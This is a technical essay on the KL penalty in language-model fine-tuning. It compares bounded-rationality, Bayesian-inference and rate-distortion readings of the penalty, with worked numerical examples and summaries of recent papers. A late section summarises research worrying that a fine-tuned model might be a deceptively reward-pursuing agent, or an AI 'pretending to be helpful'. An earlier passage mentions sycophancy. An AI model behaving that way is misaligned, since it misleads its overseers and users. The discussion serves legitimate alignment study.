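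The χ² figures match the average number of failed draws in a blind search. Finding one option among eight takes eight draws on average, seven of them failures. An agent that can check each halving separately fails once per stage on average, or three times in total. The number of draws is therefore not additive in the required sense, and the cost that Ortega and colleagues define is additive only because it is the logarithm of that number. Computing time and electricity grow with the number of draws itself.

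KL also ignores how similar the options are. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) proposes an alternative to KL and illustrates the problem with three policies that all have infinite KL divergence from the prior, although some seem closer to it than others. For a language model, moving probability from a common response to a rare paraphrase of it adds as much divergence as moving it to an equally rare response on another subject.

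### An agent that samples from its default

The theory comes with an algorithm called rejection sampling. The agent draws a response y from its default policy π0 and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest reward available. Otherwise it draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting y is proportional to π0(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), so the accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. The agent never has to list its options or compute Z, and it can examine many draws in parallel. The average number of draws depends on how common good options are under the default, not on how many options there are.

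In the three-response example at λ = 1, the agent accepts the worst response with probability 0.135, the middle one with probability 0.368 and the best one always. Weighting these by the reference probabilities gives an overall acceptance rate of 0.237, so the agent needs 4.22 draws on average. If the KL divergence measured effort as the logarithm of the number of draws, the average number of draws would be exp(KL).

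| λ | KL from reference (nats) | exp(KL) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.052 | 1.05 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 1.29 | 4.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.106 | 3.02 | 10.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.993 | 19.95 | 20.00 |

The two columns agree only when the policy almost always gives the best response. The actual number of draws is exp(r_max/λ)/Z, which is the largest ratio between π* and π0 for any response. At λ = 1, for example, tilting raises the probability of the best response from 0.05 to 0.211, a factor of 4.22. The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio under π*, whereas the logarithm of the number of draws is its maximum. The two are related by

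log(average draws) = KL(π* ‖ π0) + (r_max − mean reward under π*)/λ.

At λ = 1, this equation becomes 1.441 = 0.252 + 1.189. The last term is the average difficulty within each option's region, from the derivation above. The KL term, 0.252, is less than a fifth of the total.

The mismatch can be much larger. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and a reward high enough to give it a probability of 0.01 under π*, while every other response has the same lower reward. The divergence is only 0.082 nats, but exact sampling takes 10,000 draws on average. Nearly all of that effort is needed to produce the rare response with the correct probability.

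The agent must also know r_max. If its target is too low, the accepted responses no longer follow the tilted policy. If the target is too high, the search takes longer. At λ = 0.5, an agent that uses a target of 3 instead of 2 needs 76 draws on average instead of 10.35. With only three options, an agent that could list them would find the best one with three evaluations. The theory is meant for sets of options too large and too disorderly to search by listing them.

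### What N samples can buy

KL does set a lower limit on the number of samples. A procedure that draws N responses from the reference model and returns one of them can raise the probability of a response by at most a factor of N, because it can return only responses it has drawn. Its divergence from the reference is therefore at most log N, so reaching 5 nats takes at least 149 samples.

For best-of-N, which always returns the highest-scoring sample, researchers had long used the formula

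KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when no two responses have the same reward and each response is so rare that the N samples are unlikely to include repeats. If no response has a probability above 10⁻¹², the error at N = 1,000 is at most about two millionths of a nat. Under these conditions the divergence is close to log N − 1 for large N, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. This is the most favourable case for reading KL as a cost.

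The agent can keep sampling while the divergence hardly changes. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely responses, one better than the other, where the divergence of best-of-N stays below log 2, or 0.693 nats, however large N becomes. In the three-response example, best-of-100 has a divergence of 2.950 nats. Best-of-10,000 takes a hundred times as many samples and has a divergence of 2.996 nats, while the formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives 8.210. If all responses have the same reward, the divergence is zero however many samples the agent scores.

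*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1. Higher orders put more weight on the largest probability ratios between the two policies. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the bound becomes log N. So in best-of-N, as in rejection sampling, the number of samples corresponds to the largest ratio.

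The tilted policy is also not the best use of a limited number of samples. At λ = 1, rejection sampling takes 4.22 draws on average and yields a mean reward of 0.811. Best-of-4 takes four draws and yields 0.945, although its divergence is higher, at 0.464 nats. An agent that only had to limit its number of draws would prefer best-of-4. The tilted policy is optimal when the objective penalizes the divergence itself.

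### Scoring whole responses or parts of them

Training algorithms can do more than draw from the reference model, but the largest ratio limits them too. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, call it the coverage coefficient, because it is small when the reference model already gives good responses a reasonable probability. For a simplified class of policies, they count the samples an algorithm must draw to come close to the optimum of the penalised objective. In the worst case, this number is at least of the order of the coverage coefficient, even if the algorithm may sample from any policy in the class.

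The number of reward evaluations can be far smaller, and it does not grow with the coverage coefficient if the algorithm deliberately looks for informative responses. Foster and colleagues therefore distinguish the amount of computation required from the amount of feedback required. If human ratings are expensive and sampling is cheap, the scarce resource may have little to do with the distance from the reference model.

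*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that if an algorithm receives the reward only after a response is complete, its running time must grow with the coverage coefficient for whole responses. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores token by token can depend on the coverage of single tokens instead.

Suppose a response has 20 tokens, each with two values that are equally likely under the reference model, and only one sequence is correct. A policy that always gives that sequence has a KL divergence of 20 · log 2, or 13.9 nats, from the reference model. An agent that can check only complete sequences needs about a million draws on average to find the correct one, while an agent that can check each token as it goes needs an average of 40, or two per token. The number of draws grows exponentially with the KL divergence for the first agent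 but only linearly for the second. The assumption that costs add up over stages therefore suits an agent that can verify its progress, which fine-tuning with one score at the end of each response doesn't allow.

### Good enough answers

The rejection sampler stops at the first response that passes a random test, and Ortega and colleagues regard it as a form of Simon's satisficing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) instead uses "satisficing" to mean maximising the main reward minus a KL penalty while requiring the other rewards only to reach set thresholds. Its method, SITAlign, does this for rewards such as helpfulness and harmlessness while a model is generating a response.

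A small experiment motivates the thresholds. The researchers generated 20 responses per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, scored them with a harmlessness reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 whether they were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers conclude that raising a response's score beyond such a threshold is often unnecessary.

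At each step, SITAlign takes a few likely next tokens and estimates each reward for them by having baseline models complete the response. It then gives each secondary reward a weight. The optimal weight is zero if the response would exceed that reward's threshold anyway. The next token comes from the reference distribution tilted by the weighted sum of the estimated rewards. With helpfulness as the main reward and a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat an earlier way of combining rewards by 22.3 percent in win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4.

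The result supports treating some goals as constraints, but it is not evidence that the KL penalty is a cost of thinking. Simon's decision-maker saves effort by ending the search early, whereas SITAlign generates and scores extra completions at every token and still maximises the main reward. Its thresholds describe what people will accept, and the KL penalty is a separate term with its own coefficient. A threshold also applies to an average over possible continuations. If half scored 0 and half −24, the average would meet a threshold of −12 even though half the responses fell well short of it.

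### Whose limits?

The fine-tuned model is the most obvious candidate for the bounded agent, because the formula describes its policy. But fine-tuning normally leaves the size of the network unchanged, so the model does the same amount of computation per token as the reference model, however far its policy has moved from the reference. It does not start from the reference policy and work out a new one each time it answers. It may use more computation in total by writing longer responses, but the divergence does not measure length. A model that has learned to give one-word answers where the reference model wrote paragraphs may have a large divergence and use much less computation.

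Training does use resources, and the bound of Foster and colleagues ties some of them to the distance between π0 and π*. But training happens once, and the model can then answer any number of prompts, whereas the agent in the theory deliberates again in each situation. The penalty also adds computation to training, because the trainer has to keep a copy of the reference model and run it on the sampled responses to get their log-probabilities. Dropping the penalty would save that computation, which is hard to reconcile with a term that stands for the resources used in computing.

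Developers' limited time, money and knowledge can all influence their choice of λ, but an extra nat of divergence requires no extra thought from them. If a developer raises λ because the reward model is unreliable, the penalty protects against the reward model's errors rather than representing a cost of thinking.

The people who judge the responses are bounded agents in a more literal sense. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models them as a two-stage communication channel. A person first compresses what they value into a judgment, then expresses the judgment as feedback, such as a choice between two responses. Each stage can pass on only limited information, so the feedback cannot carry more information about the person's values than the narrower stage allows.

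From this, Cao derives a minimum error. In the simplest case, a person's aim is one of M equally likely possibilities, and any action that suits a different aim counts as a full error. If the feedback carries at most C bits about the aim, then

average error ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible aims and 3 bits of feedback, the error is at least 1 − 4/10, or 60 percent. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so Cao argues that more labels alone cannot reduce the error below this bound. Further optimisation would fit quirks of the feedback. Cao sees this as consistent with reports of sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

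The floor depends on Cao's assumption that each example has its own target and that the model receives one piece of feedback about it. If someone's aim stayed the same over many questions, the model could combine the answers, and ten fully informative yes-or-no answers would identify one aim among 1,024. The argument is therefore stronger for aims that vary from case to case than for stable values.

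Cao's analysis also contains a KL divergence, but it compares distributions over the learned parameters before and after training, and is used to bound how well the model generalises. It does not penalise responses for differing from a reference model's. λ does not measure the judges' capacity either, because changing λ does not change the amount of information in their feedback. Cao lists measuring that capacity as future work.

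### A setting or a limit?

λ does not measure a limit on any of these candidates. A developer chooses λ, can change it between runs, and can set it to zero, as some do when training on answers that a program can check. Nobody can remove a shortage of memory or time by setting a parameter to zero. In *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, Ortega (2026) says that even in the theory itself the parameter has no privileged value, and that different values reflect different attitudes to hedging.

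A defender of the decision-theoretic reading can reply that the theory describes behaviour as if the agent were limited, and never required the agent to calculate a cost. Ortega and colleagues assume that many different constraints can be condensed into one parameter, λ, and they concede that the exact relationship between their information costs and computing time or memory is unknown. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) uses the formula descriptively, to model how a bounded-rational agent responds.

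This reply defends the theory but makes it easy to satisfy, because any policy is optimal for some objective. An "as if" description is informative about an agent only if the same λ and cost function also fit the agent's choices under other rewards.

Ortega proposes a way to test this from behaviour alone. The experimenter multiplies the agent's losses by a factor t between 0 and 1 and records its average performance, on the original scale, at each value of t. For an agent with a fixed default that maximises reward minus a cost, the area under the curve of mean reward against t equals the reward minus the cost at t = 1. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the mean rewards at t = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.350, 0.548 and 0.811. Simpson's rule estimates the area from these three points as 0.559. Subtracting this from 0.811 leaves a cost of 0.252, which is λ times the KL divergence. Ortega used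 a similar method to recover the costs of three simulated learners, one governed by KL and two by other divergences, and also applied the method to a small neural network.

A fine-tuned model that had reached the optimum at each value of t would pass this test because its developer put the penalty into the objective. The test can identify the form of a cost, but not where it comes from. To tell whether the cost reflects a real limit on the agent or a setting chosen by the developer, one has to change the agent's resources, such as the time it has. Ortega cites experiments on people choosing under time pressure as support for treating the parameter as a resource. An agent with a real limit should act as if λ had fallen when it gets more time. In KL-penalised fine-tuning, extra computation with λ held fixed can only bring the policy closer to π*. In the three-response example at λ = 1, an agent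 freed from its limits would always give the best response, while a perfectly trained model would give it 21 percent of the time.

One could also remove the penalty and stop training at different points. If the resulting policies matched tilted policies with λ falling as training continued, the length of training would be acting as a limit of the kind the theory describes. This happens with an idealised algorithm in which each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr), where η is a fixed step size, and renormalises. After k updates from the reference model, the policy is exactly the tilted policy for λ = 1/(ηk). Real training changes parameters that many responses share, and its updates come from a limited number of samples, so whether its intermediate policies also match tilted policies has to be tested.

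## The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues explain the KL penalty without assuming that the decision-maker has limited computation. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring responses, which they call distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. Even if one sentence really were the best, nobody would want a model that could write only that sentence. They concede that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best output. But a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and some methods of choosing an answer, such as sampling many solutions and taking the most common one, depend on that distribution.

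In their account, the KL penalty prevents the collapse because it changes the task to updating a belief in light of evidence.

### An invented event

Bayesian inference needs a prior, which is a distribution over hypotheses, and an event whose probability depends on which hypothesis is true. Korbak and colleagues take the reference model π0 as the prior, so the hypotheses are possible responses. For the event, they introduce a binary variable O, which equals 1 if the response is "optimal", and define its probability through the reward:

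p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)).

A response with reward 0 is certain to count as optimal, and one with reward −1 has a probability of 0.368. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over responses once we know that O = 1:

p(y | O = 1) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)) / p(O = 1).

This is the tilted policy for λ = 1. For any other λ, the event has probability exp(r/λ).

If the reference model writes a response that we cannot see, and we learn only that it passed a random test, which it had probability exp(r/λ) of passing, then the tilted policy is our posterior distribution over responses. This construction comes from control as inference, a framework that recasts decision problems by assuming that an agent's behaviour was optimal and inferring what the behaviour must have been.

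Because a probability cannot exceed 1, rewards must be at most 0. In the three-response example, subtracting 2 from each reward meets this condition. At λ = 1, the probability that each response passes then equals the probability that the rejection sampler accepts it, so the invented event is the sampler accepting a draw. The overall probability of this event is 0.237.

Subtracting a constant from the reward affects the probability of the event but not the posterior. If we subtracted 3 instead of 2, the event would have a probability of 0.087. The probability of "optimality" therefore has no meaning unless something fixes the zero point of the reward. A reward with no upper limit cannot be shifted in this way.

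### The training objective as a bound

The logarithm of the event's overall probability is the log-evidence. To connect it with training, take any policy π and multiply and divide each term by π(y):

log p(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) · [ π0(y) · exp(r(y)) / π(y) ]

≥ Σ π(y) · log [ π0(y) · exp(r(y)) / π(y) ]

= E[r] − KL(π ‖ π0).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The last line is the penalised objective at λ = 1. With r/λ in place of r, the same steps give the objective divided by λ. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the log-evidence, and the gap between the two is the KL divergence of π from the posterior. Statisticians call this method variational inference. They use it when a posterior is too complicated to compute, and approximate it with the closest member of a simpler family.

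### Conditioning on something real

Training assumes that the event O happened, although nobody observes it. The inference is literal only if exp(r) is the probability of something that could happen. Korbak and colleagues give an example in which a classifier estimates the probability c(y) that a text is inoffensive, and the reward is log c(y). This reward is never positive, so it needs no shift. At λ = 1, the tilted policy is proportional to π0(y) · c(y), so it is the reference model conditioned on an inoffensive result.

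At λ = 0.5 the factor becomes c(y)², the probability of passing two independent tests. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have c = 0.9 and the other half have c = 0.5. Conditioning on one pass raises the safer half's share to 64 percent, and conditioning on two raises it to 76 percent. At λ = 0.1, which corresponds to ten passes, the share is 99.7 percent.

Whether the passes can be independent depends on what c measures. If c is the proportion of readers who would find the text inoffensive, then λ = 0.1 means that ten randomly chosen readers all find it inoffensive. But if c expresses uncertainty about a settled fact, such as whether a text contains a false statement, learning the fact twice adds nothing, so only λ = 1 is correct. Using a smaller λ means counting the same evidence several times. The inference reading can therefore determine λ, which the bounded-rationality reading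 leaves open, but only for rewards of this kind. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

Most rewards are not log-probabilities. If a developer used c itself as the reward at λ = 1, the odds of a text with c = 0.9 over one with c = 0.01 would rise by a factor of 2.4, whereas Bayes' rule requires a factor of 90. When a reward model is fitted to human comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y1) − r(y2)) is the odds that a person prefers y1 to y2, but exp(r(y)) alone is not a probability. A developer could define a real event by fixing a response y0 and using log σ(r(y) − r(y0)) as the reward, which is the log-probability that a person prefers y to y0. This reward levels off once y is clearly better than y0, while r(y) keeps rising.

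When a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, subtracting 1 from each reward gives 0 and −1. The event being conditioned on is then a pass from an unreliable checker. This checker always passes a correct answer and passes a wrong one with probability exp(−1/λ), which is 37 percent at λ = 1 and 0.005 percent at λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, its error rate falls to zero and the posterior becomes the reference model restricted to correct answers, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls the filtered model.

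The same paper suggests that developers specify the share of correct answers they want and derive λ from it. A target of 90 percent requires λ = 0.23 if the reference model answers correctly 10 percent of the time, and λ = 0.45 if it answers correctly half the time. A single value of λ therefore sets different target success rates for easy and hard problems.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

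Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it splits fine-tuning into two tasks, choosing a target distribution and then finding a way to sample from something close to it. The target need not come from exponentiating a reward. For a dialogue system that must never curse, the target could be the reference model with every cursing response removed and the others kept in their original proportions.

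Training can approximate such a target, but so can generating responses from the reference model and discarding the ones that curse, which requires no training. Separating the target from the method of approximating it also distinguishes two kinds of failure, since the target may not capture what people want, or the model may not match the target. The shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured for PPO and GRPO is of the second kind.

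Korbak and colleagues then conclude that divergence minimisation accounts for the success of KL-penalised training. Their argument borrows the form of a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists use to show that two abilities are separate by finding patients who have lost only one of them. Language models degenerate when they are trained to maximise reward without minimising divergence, but divergence minimisation works well without reward maximisation.

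Their example of the latter is distributional control, which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020). The method defines a target distribution by conditions on the text, such as that it contains a certain word or that a classifier judges it positive, and then trains a model to match that distribution. This worked, but maximising the unnormalised target as a reward, which the researchers also tried, did not. The model trained that way scored well by concentrating on a few sequences, and its samples overlapped with one another more than those of any other baseline.

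The evidence for the other half of the argument has become more mixed since 2022, because developers now often train on checkable answers with no penalty. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and tested it on 200 unseen problems. GRPO with λ = 0 made the model much more likely to prove a theorem on the first attempt. But given 16 attempts per problem, the original model did better, and on one problem the researchers examined closely, the trained model wrote the same proof all 16 times. Whether this counts as degeneration depends on whether people will use the model for one attempt or many.

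The argument also cannot show that reward information is dispensable. Distributional control does not maximise a reward, but it still needs a rule for which texts are acceptable, and that rule serves the same purpose as a reward. Since the penalised objective equals a constant minus λ times a divergence, KL-penalised training is both reward maximisation and divergence minimisation. The comparison shows which of these descriptions also applies to other methods that work.

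### When the model cannot represent the target

If a model can match the target exactly, the choice of divergence doesn't affect the optimum, because every divergence is zero at a perfect match. Otherwise, the order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters. Penalised training minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), which averages over the model's responses. Distributional control minimises the forward KL, KL(target ‖ π), which averages over responses from the target.

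Suppose the target gives probability one half to "red red" and one half to "blue blue", and the model has to choose its two words independently. Any chance of a mixed pair makes the reverse KL infinite, because the target never produces one. The best policy under reverse KL therefore always writes the same target pair. The forward KL is infinite unless the model can produce both target pairs, and it is lowest when the model chooses red and blue equally often for each word, which makes half of its outputs mixed pairs. Each policy has a divergence of log 2, measured by the KL it minimizes.

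*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tests this in a model small enough for exact calculation. The vocabulary has three tokens, sequences are three tokens long, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one about 35 percent of the time. The trained model conditions only on the previous token, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model, in which the last token depends on the first.

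At λ = 0.2, penalised training put 97 percent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At λ = 0.1, it put 97 percent on one sequence, although the filtered model gives about 49 percent to the six valid sequences that do not repeat a single token. The model of the same type with the lowest forward KL was much closer to the filtered model, with a forward KL of about 1.0, compared with 6.3 for penalised training at the smallest λ. But it preserved variety by largely failing at the task, since only 39 percent of its outputs were valid, barely more than for the reference model.

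The model's inability to represent the target was only one cause of collapse. In Marc Dymetman's paper, training at small λ still collapsed when the model was given both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model. Starting from a solution for a larger λ greatly reduced the problem.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in large models to the divergence as well. They train towards the filtered model with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. On the Lean problems, α = 0.25 solved the most theorems within 256 attempts and still beat the original model on the first attempt. Values near 1 gave first-attempt results similar to those of standard reinforcement learning. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also attributes the loss of diversity to the divergence.

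The comparison with ordinary GRPO is weaker evidence against reverse KL than it may appear, because that run had no KL penalty and so no target distribution to approximate. With a strong penalty (λ = 0.1), the model trained with GRPO failed in all 256 attempts on only three problems that the original model could solve, but it also improved on fewer problems than the unpenalised run. The penalised objective is also a reverse KL, and its target multiplies the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000. So reverse KL need not cause a large loss of coverage, although the penalised model may have kept its variety only because it had not yet moved far from the original.

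Using a forward KL as the penalty differs in effect from minimising the forward KL to a target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximising E[r] − λ · KL(π0 ‖ π) gives a policy proportional to π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the best response has a probability of 0.444 under this policy, compared with 0.211 under the usual penalty. A developer who switched penalties to protect diversity could therefore get a more concentrated policy.

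### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a model on a few kinds of output. The optimal policy gives every response a positive probability if the reference model does, so it cannot become deterministic. The proof is correct, but the guarantee gives little protection in practice. At λ = 0.05, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by exp(20), about 5 × 10⁸. If the reference model gave both equally often, the optimal policy would give the worse one about once for every 500 million times it gave the better one. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with λ = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a gap of only 0.1 produces a factor above 10⁴³.

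The penalty is also weak because dropping responses adds little to the divergence. If a policy drops responses that hold half of the reference model's probability and rescales the rest, its divergence from the reference is log 2, or 0.693 nats. At λ = 0.05, the resulting penalty is 0.035 units of reward, so the objective favors dropping those responses whenever doing so raises the reward by more than that. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of the divergence from the reference during training. As λ increased, KL(π ‖ π0), which the penalty controls, fell sharply, but KL(π0 ‖ π), which is large when a model has dropped responses, fell much more slowly.

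Small gaps in reward can represent real disagreement between people. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer response A and 40 percent prefer B. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores A higher than B by log 1.5, or about 0.405. If the reference model produces both equally often, the tilted policy reproduces the 60/40 split at λ = 1. At λ = 0.05, the odds become 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and the policy almost never produces B. In terms of the invented event, training has conditioned on twenty judgments when the data supported one. Xiao and others called this "preference collapse" in 2024 and traced it to the KL penalty itself. They proposed replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus whose coefficient is 1, which makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r) and so reproduces the split. But that formula omits the reference model, so the reward alone must distinguish sensible text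 from gibberish.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue more generally that a model can lose diversity by matching its training target exactly, because the target itself is concentrated. Equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so a correct answer that was rare compared with an equally rewarded one stays comparatively rare at every λ. This is an objection to the target, whereas Kruszewski and colleagues defend the target and object to how training approximates it.

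An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues bears on both claims. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the target should have preserved the original odds of the two answers. This explains why training did not even them out, but not why one disappeared completely, and still less why some runs settled on 2. At least part of the collapse in this experiment therefore came from training that did not reach its target.

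Their remedy changes the target by having the developer set a threshold for a good response, then raise the rewards of good but rare responses until all the good ones have the same probability. In the three-response example with λ = 1 and a threshold of 1, raising the best response's reward from 2 to 2.609 would give the two good responses probabilities of 0.330 each. In the integer task, many runs with this change gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. The method deliberately discards the prior's ranking of good responses and any difference in reward between them. That makes sense if the ranking reflects only which phrasings are common in human writing, but it loses information if the good response with the highest probability under the reference model is more likely to be right.

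*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to expected reward and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which tends to make probabilities proportional to rewards without any penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is more favourable to the penalty. It finds that the penalty preserves diversity when the base model is already capable, though it reduces training accuracy somewhat, and that it can hold back learning when the base model is weak. A posterior would behave in the same way, because it can retain only the variety already in its prior.

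### A conditioned predictor or an agent

The inference reading matters for safety if it describes the trained model and not only its target. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the text that the world would produce. A prompt conditions the predictor on some text having appeared, and carefully chosen conditions could lead it to predict useful work by humans. They also consider the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor, now conditioned on something that earns high reward.

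Hubinger and colleagues cite the 2022 result in support of the hypothesis. If the result held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true, and λ would set the strength of the update. Without a penalty, the update would be infinitely strong, as though the evidence were certain.

Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that the hypothesis is true, and worry mainly that it is hard to tell a conditioned predictor from an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively. A pretrained model contains machinery for planning because it has to predict people who plan. Training on a narrow task might reuse that machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the predictor. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the probabilities of responses and not the computation that produces them. Two models could match the same posterior on every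 training prompt and behave differently on other prompts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty, or mixing pretraining into the fine-tuning, might help by forcing the model to remain a good general predictor.

Even if fine-tuning produces a predictor, developers may not know what it has been conditioned on. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI", but it also fits "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". To make the condition clearer, the paper recommends asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, as in the classifier example. Where that is impossible, it recommends a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update. It also gives the example of a reward that is 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, where maximising reward is the same as conditioning on a cat.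 With a penalty, the two are equivalent only in the limit as λ approaches zero. At λ = 1, an image without a cat keeps 37 percent of its original weight relative to an image with one.

Hubinger and colleagues treat mode collapse as evidence that trained models depart from the Bayesian limit, and suspect there may be other, more harmful departures. They attribute the collapse to the direction of the divergence. Pretraining penalises a model for failing to predict things that people write, so the model spreads its probability widely and sometimes writes things that no person would. If human approval measures how likely a person would be to write a response, RLHF penalises the model for those unnatural outputs but not for omitting natural ones. They add that some collapse might be desirable for safety, because a model meant to predict humans should not produce text that no human would write.

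### What inference and bounded choice each add

In the inference reading, the tilted policy is the correct posterior, whereas in the bounded-agent reading it is a compromise forced by limited resources. With λ fixed, more computing power only brings a fine-tuned model closer to the tilted policy, so the inference reading describes fine-tuning better on this point. It also gives developers a target that does not depend on the training algorithm, so they can compare training with filtering, and reverse KL with forward KL, as ways to approximate that target.

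A posterior gives the probability that the reference model wrote each response, given that the response passed the test, but it doesn't determine which response to give. A person who wants one correct answer has no reason to prefer a sample from the posterior to the most reliable response in it. Bounded choice starts from the value of acting well, so it doesn't require an imagined event such as passing a test. When the reward is an arbitrary score, there may be no such event for λ to describe, but λ is still exactly the extra reward that a further nat of divergence must bring.

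The two readings also differ on what may change the starting point. A Bayesian prior records beliefs held before the evidence arrived, so wanting smaller updates is not a reason to revise it. A bounded agent, however, has a reason to move its default closer to its usual behavior, because this would reduce the average amount of information processing it needs across the situations it faces.

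## A default policy optimised across many situations

An agent that starts from the same default in every situation can reduce its average penalty by choosing that default well. Suppose situation x occurs with frequency p(x), and the agent follows a policy π(y|x) once it knows the situation. The default π0(y) cannot vary with x, because it describes how the agent acts before it takes the situation into account. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) asked which default gives the highest average free energy.

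### The average policy is the cheapest default

Hold the policies constant for now, and average them:

m(y) = Σ p(x) · π(y|x).

This average is the marginal prior. It is the distribution of actions that an observer would record over many situations without knowing which situation led to each action. For any default π0, the log-ratio in the KL divergence splits into two parts:

log [ π(y|x) / π0(y) ] = log [ π(y|x) / m(y) ] + log [ m(y) / π0(y) ].

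Now average each term over the situations and over the actions the agent takes in them. The left-hand side becomes the average KL divergence of the policies from the default. The first term on the right becomes their average divergence from m, which information theorists call the mutual information, I. The last term depends only on the action, and actions have the distribution m overall, so it becomes KL(m ‖ π0). Hence

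average KL(π ‖ π0) = I + KL(m ‖ π0).

The default π0 appears only in the last term, which is zero when π0 equals m and positive otherwise. The marginal prior m therefore gives the lowest average penalty, and any other default adds exactly λ · KL(m ‖ π0) to it.

For example, suppose two situations are equally frequent, and the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in one and 0.5 each in the other. The marginal prior is (0.7, 0.3), and the average divergence from it is 0.102 nats. With an even split as the default, the divergence is 0.368 nats in the first situation and zero in the second, or 0.184 on average. The extra 0.082 nats is the divergence of (0.7, 0.3) from an even split.

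*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) calls this equation the "compensation identity". The equation resembles the fact that, for points in space, the average squared distance from any reference point equals the average squared distance from their centre of gravity plus the squared distance between that centre and the reference point. The Indian Institute of Science's *lecture 25* makes the same comparison. However, the result depends on the order of the KL arguments. If the penalty were KL(π0 ‖ π), the best default would be the normalised geometric mean of the policies, which is (0.75, 0.25) in the example.

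### A penalty on depending on the situation

With the marginal prior as the default, the average penalty is λ · I, where I is the mutual information between situation and action. It measures how much an action reveals about the situation, and it equals the entropy of the marginal minus the average entropy of the policies. In the example, this is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats. An observer who knows both policies starts with even odds on the two situations. Seeing the first action raises the probability of the first situation to 64 percent, and seeing the second lowers it to 17 percent.

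If the agent has the same policy in every situation, its actions carry no information about the situation and I is zero, whether it always takes one action or chooses at random among many. Under a uniform default, the agent that always takes one action incurs a larger penalty because its behaviour is less varied. If the default is instead optimised across situations, the penalty depends only on how much the agent's policy differs between them.

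The agent's problem is now to maximise

average reward − λ · I.

This is the rate-distortion problem, which Claude Shannon introduced to study lossy compression. A sender describes a stream of symbols to a receiver, who reconstructs them with some error. Shannon's theory gives the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average error below a chosen limit. That number is the lowest mutual information between the original and the reconstruction that meets the limit. In decision-making, the situation corresponds to the original symbol, the action to the reconstruction, and the negative of the reward to the error. Just as an image compressor saves data by giving similar images the same description, a bounded agent lowers its penalty by responding in the same way to situations that call for similar actions, which Genewein and Braun call abstraction.

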